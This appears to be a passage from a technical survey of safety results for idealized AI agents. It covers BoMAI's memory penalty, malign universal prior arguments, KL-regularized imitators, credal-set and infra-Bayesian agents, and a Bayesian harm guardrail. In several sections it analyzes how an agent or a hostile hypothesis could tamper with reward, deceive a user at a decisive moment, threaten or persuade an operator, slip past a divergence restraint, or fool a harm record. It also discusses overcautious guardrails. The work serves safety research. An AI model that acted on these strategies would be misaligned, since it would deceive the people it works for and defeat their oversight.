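1. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that the agent eventually stops choosing models that use more memory than the true one.
2. By assumption, every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues call this the Space Requirements Assumption.
3. The probability that the agent eventually uses only benign models therefore also approaches 1.

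The argument depends mostly on the second step. A dangerous model might describe the room slightly less precisely and use the memory saved to track the outside world. The assumption excludes this only for models above some unknown level of accuracy. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues report that among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard of learning tasks, memory use rises with the size of the environment. This supports the idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but none of those agents had to choose between two accounts of its own reward.

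The size of the penalty also matters. Suppose a tampering model needs 10 more cells than the true one, but its program is 30 bits shorter, and the rest of the prior depends only on program length. With $\beta = 1/2$, the penalty for the extra cells is only 10 bits, so the tampering model has about a million times the prior weight of the true one. The true model has more weight only if $\beta$ is below 1/8. But a stricter penalty also slows learning. If the true model needs 1,000 cells, even $\beta = 1/8$ gives a crude model that uses no memory a 3,000-bit advantage, which the agent needs evidence to overcome.

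The theorem covers only the long run. For the early period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would quickly learn, while the mentor is in control, that opening the door ends its rewards. It would learn this well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. They also acknowledge that BoMAI has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct, and that it might try threats.

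The theorem holds however the prior weights programs of equal memory, because $\beta$ can be made as small as necessary. But even slight contamination of the prior can break it. With $\beta = 1/8$ and a true model that needs 1,000 cells of memory, the true model's prior weight is below $2^{-3000}$. An equally accurate tampering model, added with a weight above $2^{-3000}$ and no memory penalty, would always outweigh the true model.

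## Hostile hypotheses inside the universal prior

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior is "malign" because it contains simple universes whose inhabitants would try to influence whoever makes decisions with the prior. This would be worse than a tampering model like the one BoMAI might learn, which is a wrong theory of where reward comes from but contains nobody trying to mislead the agent. People have debated Christiano's argument since, mostly online, and LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* page lists ten posts on the subject from 2018 to 2025.

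### How the inhabitants would do it

Suppose a user feeds a camera's recording into Solomonoff's prior and asks what the camera will show next. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, restates Christiano's argument, which is roughly as follows.

1. A very short program can run a whole universe. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The prior penalizes a program for its length but not for its running time.
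2. In some of these universes, intelligent life evolves and spreads until it controls much of what is there. The program needs no extra code for this.
3. To make predictions, the program has to print a sequence, so it needs a rule for reading one out of its universe, such as "print this cell every thousand ticks". The inhabitants can't see the rule, but they can work out which rules are simplest and take control of those cells.
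4. They simulate other universes, look for users of the prior, and write into the cells what a user's camera will record. The program then predicts as well as the true one and keeps its weight.
5. When the user faces an important decision, they write something false that tips it their way.

The inhabitants want to gain resources or spread their values in the user's universe. If the user is deciding which program to run next, for example, the inhabitants might get the user to run one that creates them there.

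Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then turns hostile need not be any longer because of the turn, since the program's inhabitants think of it themselves and no line of code describes it. Xu is replying to the objection that such a program must be longer than one that simply predicts correctly.

### A sum in bits

How much these universes matter depends on their weight relative to the honest hypothesis, which describes our own universe and locates the camera within it. The formula below illustrates the argument but is not Xu's own.

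1. Suppose the honest hypothesis takes $H$ bits. Its weight is $2^{-H}$.
2. Suppose the hostile universe and its reading rule take $b$ bits. Its inhabitants don't know which user will read their output, so they have to divide their predictions among many possible data streams.
3. If they divided them as the prior does, our camera's stream would get a share of about $2^{-H}$. The hostile hypothesis would then have a weight of $2^{-(b+H)}$ and always lose.
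4. But they can ignore streams that nobody uses for important decisions, and users whose version of the prior gives their universe little weight. If the remaining streams make up a fraction $2^{-g}$ of the total, our stream's share rises by a factor of $2^g$.
5. The odds of the hostile hypothesis against the honest one are therefore

$$2^{\,g-b}$$

The length $H$ cancels out, so it doesn't matter how complicated our universe is. The hostile hypothesis gets more weight if choosing targets saves more bits than describing the hostile universe requires.

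Xu estimates that a hostile hypothesis needs about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, to specify the rule of the Game of Life, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a rule for reading out cells. Xu also estimates that the hypothesis saves at most about 40 bits, guessing that one user in a million to one in a billion has a suitable version of the prior and that one decision in a thousand is important. Christiano guesses that far fewer bits are needed, because he counts all such universes together and puts their combined weight above one in a million or one in a billion.

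| Cost $b$ | Saving $g$ | Which hypothesis has more weight |
|---|---|---|
| 128 bits (Xu's single universe) | 40 bits | Honest, by $2^{88}$, or about $3 \times 10^{26}$ |
| 30 bits (Christiano's one in a billion) | 40 bits | Hostile, by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000 |
| 128 bits | 200 bits | Hostile, by $2^{72}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$ |

Xu still expects the hostile side to do well, because singling out an important decision made with a particular version of the prior should take at least a megabyte of information. By the last row, saving 200 bits of that megabyte would be plenty. However, the inhabitants still have to predict most of the observations, so they save less than the full megabyte. Nobody has a good estimate of either number, and an error of ten bits in either changes the odds by a factor of about a thousand.

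An honest program could save the same bits by describing important data streams directly. Christiano doubts that it would be shorter than the hostile one, because it would have to contain a description of the prior, which may well take more bits than describing a universe where somebody eventually works the prior out.

### Whether the inhabitants could succeed

The simplest reading rules start printing at the beginning of time, before anyone has evolved to control the output. According to Xu, Christiano answers that the honest hypothesis has the same problem, because a camera also appears late in its universe's history. Some large numbers have very short descriptions, so a rule can specify certain late starting times in few bits. But most large numbers don't, and *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) credits Abram Demski with noticing that pointing to a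 very late time may take too many bits. Intelligent life would then have to evolve fairly quickly to control the output.

The inhabitants also never find out whether anything they write reaches a user. They can write to many channels at once, and if they control the right one only one time in a thousand, that adds ten bits to $b$. Those ten bits would eliminate the lead in the second row of the table but not in the last.

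The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more basic objection in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). The universal prior is uncomputable, so the inhabitants of a computable universe can neither run it nor simulate anyone who does. They can only simulate users of some practical substitute. Practical predictors favour fast programs, and a program that has to run a whole universe before it predicts anything is extremely slow. The inhabitants therefore can't calculate the effects of their influence on the universal prior, and they have hardly any influence on the practical predictors they can simulate.

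A commenter replies with the example of ten experts who advise a government. One of them can guess how the government decides whom to trust, and exploit this, without building a copy of the government. In response, nostalgebraist argues that approximations are risky here because the prior contains the inhabitants who are reasoning about it, so a small error in their model of the prior may change the answer completely. The commenter's example shows that the inhabitants wouldn't need an exact simulation, but not that a rough one would be good enough to fake a camera's record for years.

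Different civilizations might also try to influence predictions in different directions and cancel each other out. Xu doubts this, because a hypothesis's weight falls exponentially with its length and a single universe may dominate any given version of the prior. Even if a hundred universes were equally influential, each could act with a probability of 1% and otherwise let the others act.

### Changing the machine

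Switching to another universal machine can easily change description lengths by more than the gap between $g$ and $b$. The Game of Life programs that Xu cites range from 6 to 96 bytes depending on the language, a difference of 720 bits, which is enough to reverse the result in any row of the table.

Choosing a machine on which the Game of Life requires a long program would make some other universe's program short, and that universe's inhabitants would have a reason to target users of the machine. Forbidding dangerous programs is no easier. Xu imagines a version of Python in which programmers must type every letter ten times. The shortest way to write almost any long program in it is to type `exec` with the repeated letters and then give it ordinary Python as text, which bypasses any safety feature of the new language. Honest and hostile programs would both use this method, so its added length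 doesn't change their relative odds.

A dogmatic prior misleads an agent because somebody built a machine that favours one particular threat. That threat is the same whoever uses the prior, and choosing an unrigged machine removes it. A hostile hypothesis, by contrast, contains reasoners who can take the designer's choice of machine into account. No choice of machine removes such hypotheses, because every universal prior gives them some weight, and the machine affects only how much. *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025) uses malign-prior arguments as evidence that choosing a machine is an important decision that Solomonoff's theory leaves open.

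Xu's most direct countermeasure is to make the choice of machine unpredictable, by letting it depend on very precise historical data that would take a lot of computation to simulate. If the inhabitants can't tell which machine a user has, they lose the 30 bits they saved by targeting suitable machines. In the second row of the table, $g$ falls from 40 to 10, and the honest hypothesis leads by about a million to one. The countermeasure increases total log loss by at most the length, in bits, of an interpreter for the chosen machine. It fails if some universes can simulate history with little computation, or if different civilizations coordinate to divide all the machines among themselves.

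### Penalizing slow programs

The speed prior, which Schmidhuber listed among the options for a Gödel machine, reduces the weight of programs that run for a long time. In the form Xu describes, a program of $\ell$ bits that runs for $t$ steps has a weight of about

$$2^{-(\ell + \log_2 t)} = \frac{2^{-\ell}}{t}$$

A hostile universe has to produce a civilization that then simulates the user's world. If this takes a million times as many steps as the honest hypothesis, the penalty is 20 bits. That would turn the hostile hypothesis's ten-bit lead in the second row into a ten-bit lead for the honest one.

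But a program that simulates our universe from the beginning is slow too. If it needs $10^{60}$ steps, its penalty is 199 bits, and the upper bound on the predictor's total log loss rises by the same amount. A strict time limit would exclude the program. Commenters on Wyeth's post discuss a predictor that considers only programs below a fixed length and running time. It still predicts nearly as well as the best program within those limits, but the limits would probably rule out any program that simulates our universe. The best remaining program might be an efficient reasoner that the search happened to find, possibly with goals of its own.

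Xu reports a related point by Evan Hubinger, that a fast program may contain a slower one. A program that must find an answer quickly might search for a neural network that computes it, and the network it finds could use its spare computing time for something else. A speed penalty therefore works well against civilizations that need billions of years to evolve, but much less well against a goal-directed program that is already fast.

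### More data

Collecting more data before asking for a prediction doesn't help rule out a hostile hypothesis that copies the honest one, even though a universal prior comes with guarantees about its total error. The two hypotheses predict every observation equally well until the hostile one starts to predict differently, so the odds between them don't change before then.

Suppose the hostile hypothesis is ahead by 1,000 to 1, and at the turn it gives the true outcome almost no probability. The mixture then gives the truth a probability of about 1/1,001, a log loss of ten bits. That observation removes the hostile hypothesis, so the mixture never makes this error again. Its total excess loss over an infinite future is ten bits, which the theory allows. The guarantee limits how often the mixture is badly wrong, but the inhabitants may need only one bad error at the right moment.

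Choosing a moment for the turn becomes harder as time passes. A hypothesis that spreads the turn evenly over a million moments gives each only a millionth of its weight, so the inhabitants would do better to pick a single moment that is easy to describe. Fewer than $2^k$ descriptions are shorter than $k$ bits, so such moments eventually become rare. Wyeth concludes that the user should eventually learn that nobody will intervene, but that fear of intervention might still have some influence for many years.

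Even that reassurance is incomplete for an agent because, as with a dogmatic prior, an agent that obeys a threat never gets to refute it. The guarantee also doesn't cover worlds that respond to the predictor's output, since such worlds may not be computable.

### Limiting memory

A hostile universe needs memory for its cells, its inhabitants and the worlds they simulate. Halving a program's weight for every memory cell it uses would remove nearly all such universes, but it would also remove any detailed model of our own planet, which has about $10^{51}$ electrons. A person who takes in ten million bits per second receives only about $2.5 \times 10^{16}$ bits in 80 years. A program that listed all those bits would be penalised far less than one that simulated the Earth, but it would predict nothing beyond the end of its list. The prior would favour compact local models, which may predict one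 room well but miss anything that arrives from outside.

BoMAI penalizes the memory a model uses during an episode, but not between episodes. A hostile model could therefore simulate its universe between episodes and carry only a compact model of the room into the next episode. The only extra memory penalized would then be the few cells that store its plan.

### The same worry without Solomonoff

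Wyeth used to think that if the prior gives high weight to being in somebody's simulation, perhaps that is correct and we should worry about it too. Wyeth partly gave up this view because Solomonoff's theory ignores the fact that something inside the world has to do the predicting. Under the prior, the observations might come from the inside of a star, so the honest hypothesis needs extra bits to place them at a sensor on an inhabited planet. The hostile hypothesis avoids many of these bits because the inhabitants of its universe care only about decision-makers. Wyeth still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice, because the hostile universe would have to be simple, evolve life quickly, have plenty of computing power, and produce inhabitants who care a great deal about other universes.

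A review posted under Xu's essay also attributes the problem to hypotheses that refer directly to the agent's own observations. It argues that any powerful agent built this way is at risk if it prefers simple explanations and can reason about who might simulate it, even if it uses a speed prior or a neural network. On this view, the remedy is to change what the hypotheses are about, because changing their weights won't be enough.

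Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument without the universal prior. In the example, humanity asks an honest oracle whether to fight an alien civilization or accept its demands. The oracle reasons that simulations of such moments take few resources to run and probably far outnumber the real ones. It infers what the simulators are likely to want, predicts that they will arrange a good outcome if humanity gives in, and recommends surrender.

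Matolcsi argues that the main mistake was asking for a probability when expected value is what matters. Suppose the oracle is 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, but the decision affects a million times as much if it isn't. The real case then counts for $0.001 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}000$, against 0.999 for the simulated case, so the advice should fit the real world. This argument works for someone who cares about how much of the world a decision affects, but not for AIXI, whose reward lies between 0 and 1 whether or not it is in a simulation.

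### Staying close to an imitator

A simplicity prior can cause trouble even if no hypothesis contains anyone hostile, because of the weight it gives to unfamiliar behaviour. Developers often train a language model to earn reward while penalizing it for straying from a second model that imitates humans, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence summed over the trained model's actions. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that this restraint can be very weak if the imitator is a Bayesian mixture with a universal prior.

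1. The imitator has watched a human, but it can't be sure how the human would behave after an event that has never happened before. One of its hypotheses is that the human acts normally until the event and then pursues some simple goal.
2. The data so far fit this hypothesis as well as the ordinary one. If the switch takes $k$ extra bits to describe, the hypothesis has $2^{-k}$ times the weight of the ordinary one.
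3. The imitator therefore gives any course of action at least about $2^{-k}$ times the probability that the switching hypothesis gives it. An agent that follows the switching hypothesis after the event accumulates a divergence of at most about $k$ bits, however long it continues.

Suppose $k = 30$, and the agent takes 1,000 strange actions, each of which the real human would take with probability one in a thousand. Each action adds about ten bits when measured against the real human, for a total of about 10,000. The total is at most about 30 when measured against the imitator, because after the first few strange actions the imitator assigns a higher probability to more of them. A limit of 100 bits would stop the agent in the first case but not in the second.

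Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found signs that the problem could matter in practice, although they say today's systems are too weak to show the full effect.

The value of $k$ depends on the prior, and another universal machine could make it 10 or 1,000. Regardless of the prior's weights, the penalty for switching has a fixed limit, while the behaviour can go on forever. More data help only with events that have already happened, and an agent can always wait for a new event or cause one. A prior that excluded switching would fix this, but the imitator could then never learn that real people change their behaviour in new circumstances.

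Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which asks for help when its plausible models of the human make different predictions. AIXI Labs, a research group announced in July 2026, hopes to develop Cohen's conservative variants of AIXI into practical agents.

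## Agents that act on a set of priors

An imitator that asks for help when its models disagree uses the spread of its beliefs instead of averaging them. An agent can do the same with its whole prior by holding a set of priors, called a credal set, and considering all of them when it chooses an action. This may make safety conclusions less sensitive to the prior, because nobody has to pick the right one. Whether it does depends on the decision rule and, even more, on which priors are in the set.

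*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) motivates credal sets with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually pay less for a $100 bet on the second urn than for the same bet on the first, whichever colour they bet on. No single prior explains this if people value bets by expected payoff, because a bet on red and a bet on black from the same urn must be worth $100 together. But someone who allows for any chance of red between 0.4 and 0.6 in the second urn, and values each bet by its worst case, will pay up to $50 for either bet on the first urn and up to $40 for either bet on the second.

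### Four decision rules

Suppose the short-sighted lever agent's set contains every prior that gives the generous environment a weight $p$ between 0.2 and 0.8. Besides the steady lever, worth 0.5, and the uncertain lever, worth $0.2 + 0.6p$, the agent now has a blended lever worth $0.33 + 0.3p$, which is 0.02 less than the expected value of a coin flip between the other two. An option's regret under a prior is how far its value falls below that of the best option under that prior.

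| Lever | Value at p = 0.2 | Value at p = 0.8 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Uncertain | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Blended | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

The four standard rules give four different answers:

- Maxmin expected utility picks the option with the best worst case, which is the steady lever.
- Maximality rejects an option only if some other option is better under every prior in the set. It permits all three levers.
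- E-admissibility permits an option only if it is best under at least one prior in the set. It permits the steady and uncertain levers. The blended lever comes closest at $p = 0.5$, where it is worth 0.48 and the others 0.50.
- Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is the blended lever.

If the agent may flip a coin to choose between the steady and uncertain levers, doing so beats the blended lever under every prior, so maximality rules out the blended lever too. The minimax-regret choice becomes the coin flip, whose largest regret is 0.09. Kosoy points out that randomizing can also improve the worst case. If the second urn might contain only one colour, a bet on either red or black could be certain to lose, but choosing the colour by a fair coin flip wins half the time whatever the urn contains.

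Most of the work on idealized agents uses maxmin. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived it in 1989 from a set of axioms about preferences. Kosoy and Pathak describe these axioms as natural in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026). AIXI also follows a maxmin rule if one interprets its missing probability as ignorance, as Wyeth and Hutter do with the Choquet integral.

### When the worst case changes nothing

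Suppose a designer distrusts the base prior and gives the agent a contamination class around it, where any environment can be a contaminant. The agent then chooses its policy by maxmin. The result follows from a short derivation that is not from the literature.

1. If the contaminant is $\nu$, a policy $\pi$ is worth $(1-\varepsilon)V(\pi) + \varepsilon V_\nu(\pi)$, where $V(\pi)$ is its value under the base prior.
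2. No value can be below 0, and one possible contaminant gives zero reward whatever the agent does.
3. The worst case for every policy is therefore

$$\min_\nu \left[(1-\varepsilon)V(\pi) + \varepsilon V_\nu(\pi)\right] = (1-\varepsilon)\,V(\pi)$$

All values shrink by the same factor, so the agent ranks policies as it did before. An agent with a dogmatic base prior therefore stays dogmatic, whether $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 or 0.9. Experience doesn't change this, because after any history the worst contaminant is a script that predicted the history perfectly and gives no reward from then on, which again shrinks every policy's value by the same factor. A complexity penalty won't exclude the environment that always gives zero reward, since its program is about as short as possible.

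Minimax regret also returns the base prior's choice here, because the contaminants can favour any action over any other by the same amount. Maximality does something quite different. If the base prior prefers action $a$ to action $b$ by $D$, the lead of $a$ can fall as low as $(1-\varepsilon)D - \varepsilon$. The two actions become incomparable whenever

$$D \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

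With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that covers every gap up to 0.0101. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, raising the next reward from 0 to 1 adds only 0.01 to the value, so maximality can't recommend taking a reward that has no downside. E-admissibility is no more decisive, because for any action in this range some contaminant gives full reward after that action and none after the others.

So the same class gives one agent no extra caution and leaves another with hardly any guidance. To get useful caution, the designer has to leave some contaminants out. Suppose a safe action is worth 0.5 and a risky one 0.6 under the base prior. If the only contaminants are environments that punish the risky action and leave the safe one as it was, a maxmin agent switches to the safe action once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1/6. If they punish only the safe action, it never switches. The class does the work,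 and choosing it takes the same sort of judgement as choosing a prior. (A few conclusions escape this. Deferring to a human who never errs is at least as good as bypassing the off switch under every prior, so no credal set can make bypassing it look better.)

### Information that makes beliefs vaguer

Updating every member of a credal set by Bayes' rule, as Cozman does, can have a strange effect, called dilation.

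Someone tosses two coins out of sight. The first is fair. The second lands heads with some unknown probability $q$ between 0.1 and 0.9. The agent then hears whether the two coins match. If they do, the probability that the first coin landed heads is

$$\frac{0.5\,q}{0.5\,q + 0.5\,(1-q)} = q$$

If they don't match, it is $1-q$. The agent began with a probability of exactly 0.5 for the fair coin, but ends up with a range from 0.1 to 0.9 whichever report it hears.

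Suppose the agent can choose between a sure payoff of 0.4 and a bet that pays 1 if the fair coin landed heads. Without the report, the bet has an expected payoff of 0.5, so a maxmin agent bets. After either report, the bet's lowest expected payoff across the agent's priors is 0.1, so the agent takes the 0.4. An agent that foresees this would pay up to 0.1 to avoid hearing the report. In 2008, Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld published examples of this kind, which show that Good's theorem about free information fails for maxmin agents. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele later argued that decision rules that only permit an agent to refuse free evidence are better than rules that require it to. Maximality only permits refusal, because it allows both the bet and the sure payoff after the report.

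This discourages exploration, because a maxmin agent may turn down an experiment that sacrifices no reward, and it undervalues experiments that do sacrifice some. In the lever example with $\gamma = 0.9$, a trial of the uncertain lever gains 0.236 in the generous environment and loses 0.045 in the stingy one. An agent with the single prior $p = 0.5$ expects to gain 0.096 from the trial. A maxmin agent whose weights run from 0.1 to 0.9 evaluates the trial at $p = 0.1$, where the expected loss is 0.017, so it never runs the trial. Since it learns nothing from the steady lever, its credal set never shrinks. A minimax-regret agent would run the trial, at least if these are the only two plans, because running it risks a regret of 0.017 and skipping it risks 0.208.

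A set can also be too wide to learn from. If the maxmin agent did pull the uncertain lever three times and got three rewards, its range would narrow from 0.1–0.9 to 0.88–0.998. But if it had started with every weight strictly between 0 and 1, its range would not narrow at all, because for any run of rewards, some starting weight is low enough to stay close to 0 after updating. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, uses this failure of inductive learning to argue against spreading belief over the whole interval whenever evidence is lacking.

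### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, accept that a pessimistic agent won't explore, and give it a mentor to learn from. At each step the agent does the following:

1. It ranks its world-models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their total exceeds a threshold $\beta$, such as 0.95.
2. It finds the policy with the best worst case among those models.
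3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posterior, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world.
4. If this beats the worst case from step 2 by more than a random positive margin, or if that worst case is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

Each of these models gets full weight, whereas a contaminant is mixed with a base prior. A model that predicts zero reward whatever the agent does would therefore make every policy's worst case zero, and the agent would then call its mentor. Under Cohen and Hutter's assumption that the true rewards never fall below some positive minimum, this happens only finitely often.

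Like Mentee, this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. The safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has not happened yet. With probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice. Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment $\mu$, and $c_E$ is a constant that depends on the event. Nobody has to tell the agent what $E$ is, or even think of it beforehand.

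The proof relies on the same trick as the dogmatic prior, but here the trick makes the agent safer. It uses an environment that copies the true one until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until $E$ happens, the copy's weight stays at $c_E$ times the true environment's. If $\beta$ is high enough to keep the copy in the set, the worst-case value of causing $E$ is zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

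The theorem requires the agent's class to contain the true environment and every world-model within some limit on computing time and memory. Checking whether $E$ has happened must also fit within that limit. These conditions allow very general environments, but the bound is sensitive to the prior. With $w(\mu) = 0.01$ and $c_E = 0.001$, a 99% guarantee requires $1-\beta$ to be at most one in ten million. Switching to a universal machine on which the true environment's program is 100 bits longer would shrink this maximum by a factor of about $10^{30}$.

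Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone for a while at the start, after which the true environment would have a much larger weight. That should help with $w(\mu)$ but not with $c_E$, because the punishing copy gains weight at exactly the same rate as the true environment. If describing the event takes 20 extra bits, $c_E$ is about one in a million however long the mentor has acted alone.

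A sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave unprecedented events to the mentor even when they are good, such as the first cure for a disease. But it doesn't simply copy the mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and an action that gives 0.5, and the agent comes to favour the better action at every level of $\beta$.

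### Hypotheses that leave something open

All of this assumes that the agent's class of environments contains the true one. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, calls an environment outside the class non-realizable. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory built for this case. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, launched it in 2020 with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*.

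An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes only part of the environment. For each action, it gives a credal set of possible outcomes, and it counts as true if the environment always stays inside that set. In one of Kosoy's examples, a city has to time its traffic lights. The residents of one neighbourhood make a steady number of leisure trips on average, but split them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema. A hypothesis can state the average total and allow any split. Within each hypothesis, the agent plans for the worst case.

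Infra-Bayesian updating deals with the trouble in the coin example. As Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain, ordinary updating throws away whatever would have happened after a different observation, while the infra-Bayesian rule keeps its expected payoff as an offset. Suppose the agent plans to bet after either report, and hears that the coins match. Leaving out a final rescaling that doesn't affect the comparison, it reasons like this:

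1. A report of "no match" would have contributed $0.5(1-q)$ to the plan's expected payoff. This is the offset.
2. Betting now contributes $0.5q$, so the total is 0.5 for every $q$.
3. Taking the sure payoff contributes $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, so the total is $0.2 + 0.5(1-q)$. Its worst case is 0.25, at $q = 0.9$.

The agent bets as planned and no longer has a reason to avoid the report. The drawback is that payoffs from a branch it knows is not real still affect its choice.

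Infra-Bayesian learning guarantees measure regret against a modest standard. Let $V^*$ be the best reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis but not what the environment would do within it. The regret after $T$ rounds is $T\,V^*$ minus the agent's expected total reward. Aryal and colleagues built a bandit that shows how low this standard can be. One arm gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and the probabilities may change every round. Their agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of reward, and it would keep doing so even if the first arm kept giving more reward. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that an adversary might be using the first arm as bait.

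Vague hypotheses are less harmful here than in a contamination class. Several hypotheses can be true at once. Appel and Kosoy (2025) note in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an agent with low regret on all of them earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. A hypothesis that allows anything, including zero reward forever, is always true but guarantees nothing, so it doesn't lower the reward that the others guarantee.

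Kosoy's 2024 thesis proves that regret relative to this standard grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, apart from logarithmic factors, for a broad class of bandits in which the credal sets depend on the arm in a regular way. Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to tasks made of repeated episodes. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of length $H$ and $T$ episodes, their regret bound is of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$. The algorithm that achieves it is too slow for large problems.

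Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm for a narrower class, with regret again of order $\sqrt{T}$. They had proved a bound of order $T^{2/3}$, which the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved to $\sqrt{T}$. For a million rounds, this reduces the leading term from 10,000 to 1,000. The simpler version of the algorithm keeps a guess for each arm of the set of average outcomes it allows. These sets start out too small, so their worst cases look better than they should. The agent plays the arm with the best guessed worst case and enlarges that arm's set whenever the outcomes fall outside it. The agent is thus optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic within each hypothesis, and the optimism gives it an incentive to explore that plain maxmin lacks.

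Small extensions of this class are NP-hard, meaning that an efficient algorithm for them would also solve many problems that most computer scientists believe can't be solved efficiently. In most of Kosoy and Pathak's cases, finding the best arm is NP-hard even when the true hypothesis is known.

These bounds depend on the class, which must contain at least one true partial description, but not on the prior weights. They also provide little information about traps, because a bandit has the same arms every round and an episodic task restarts after every episode.

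Aryal and colleagues tested the effect of a severe but reversible loss. In risky worlds, the arm that gives rewards more often also occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. Their infra-Bayesian agent considers a set of safe and risky worlds without assigning weights to them. When 99% of worlds were risky, its median regret, measured this time against the best policy for the actual world, was 9.6. A Bayesian agent that gave risky worlds a prior of 1% had a median regret of about 610, and one with the correct prior of 99% did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. The set protects against a badly wrong prior only if it includes the risky worlds, and it leads to substantially more regret than a correct prior when those worlds are rare.

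### Bounds on the probability of harm

A designer can also use a set of theories to check an agent's actions without changing how the agent chooses them. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that blocks an action if it might be too likely to cause harm. Nobody knows the true theory of the world, so the guardrail needs an upper bound on the probability of harm under that theory.

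The most cautious plausible theory is the one with the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, then with enough data this theory's probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability, but the result doesn't specify how much data this takes.

An agent's observations depend on what it has done, so Bengio and colleagues also prove bounds for arbitrary data. These start from a limit on bad luck: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior weight of the true theory never falls below $\delta w^*$, where $w^*$ is its prior weight. If $w_i$ is the posterior weight of theory $i$, $h_i$ is the probability of harm under it and $h^*$ is the true probability, it follows that

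$$h^* \le \frac{\max_i\, w_i h_i}{\delta\, w^*}$$

The guardrail can get a tighter bound by considering only some of the theories. It goes through them from most to least probable and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and all those before it. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta w^*$, the true theory stays in this set at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. While it does, the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set is an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

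Both bounds get worse as $w^*$ falls. The table uses invented figures: $\delta = 0.05$, a largest product $w_i h_i$ of 0.001, and a leading theory with half the posterior weight. The last column is calculated from a formula in the paper.

| Prior weight of the true theory | First bound on harm | α must be below | Most theories the set can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.025 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 139 |
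| 0.01 | 2, which excludes nothing | 0.0005 | 1,386 |

The second bound can never exceed 1, but the lower the true theory's prior weight, the more theories the set has to include, and a single alarming one is enough to block an action. If the true theory has a weight of $2^{-100}$, almost any theory that still fits the data can block an action.

This does make the guardrail hard to subvert. As long as the true theory is in the set, a hostile hypothesis can only raise the estimate of harm, so it could stop useful actions but could not get a harmful one approved. Bengio and colleagues point out that the guardrail can also block tampering with the official record of harm. A theory that predicts harm itself and one that predicts the record agree as long as the record is accurate, like the world and signal hypotheses about reward. With a small enough $\alpha$, the set is likely to contain both,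 so the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering if the theory about harm itself counts tampering as harm.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit with ten arms that explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold. The agent began with equal weights on 1,024 possible reward rules, so a 95% guarantee needs $\alpha$ below 0.00005. When $\alpha$ was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like one that averages the probability of harm over the posterior. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless actions might reduce it.

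### The case against credal sets

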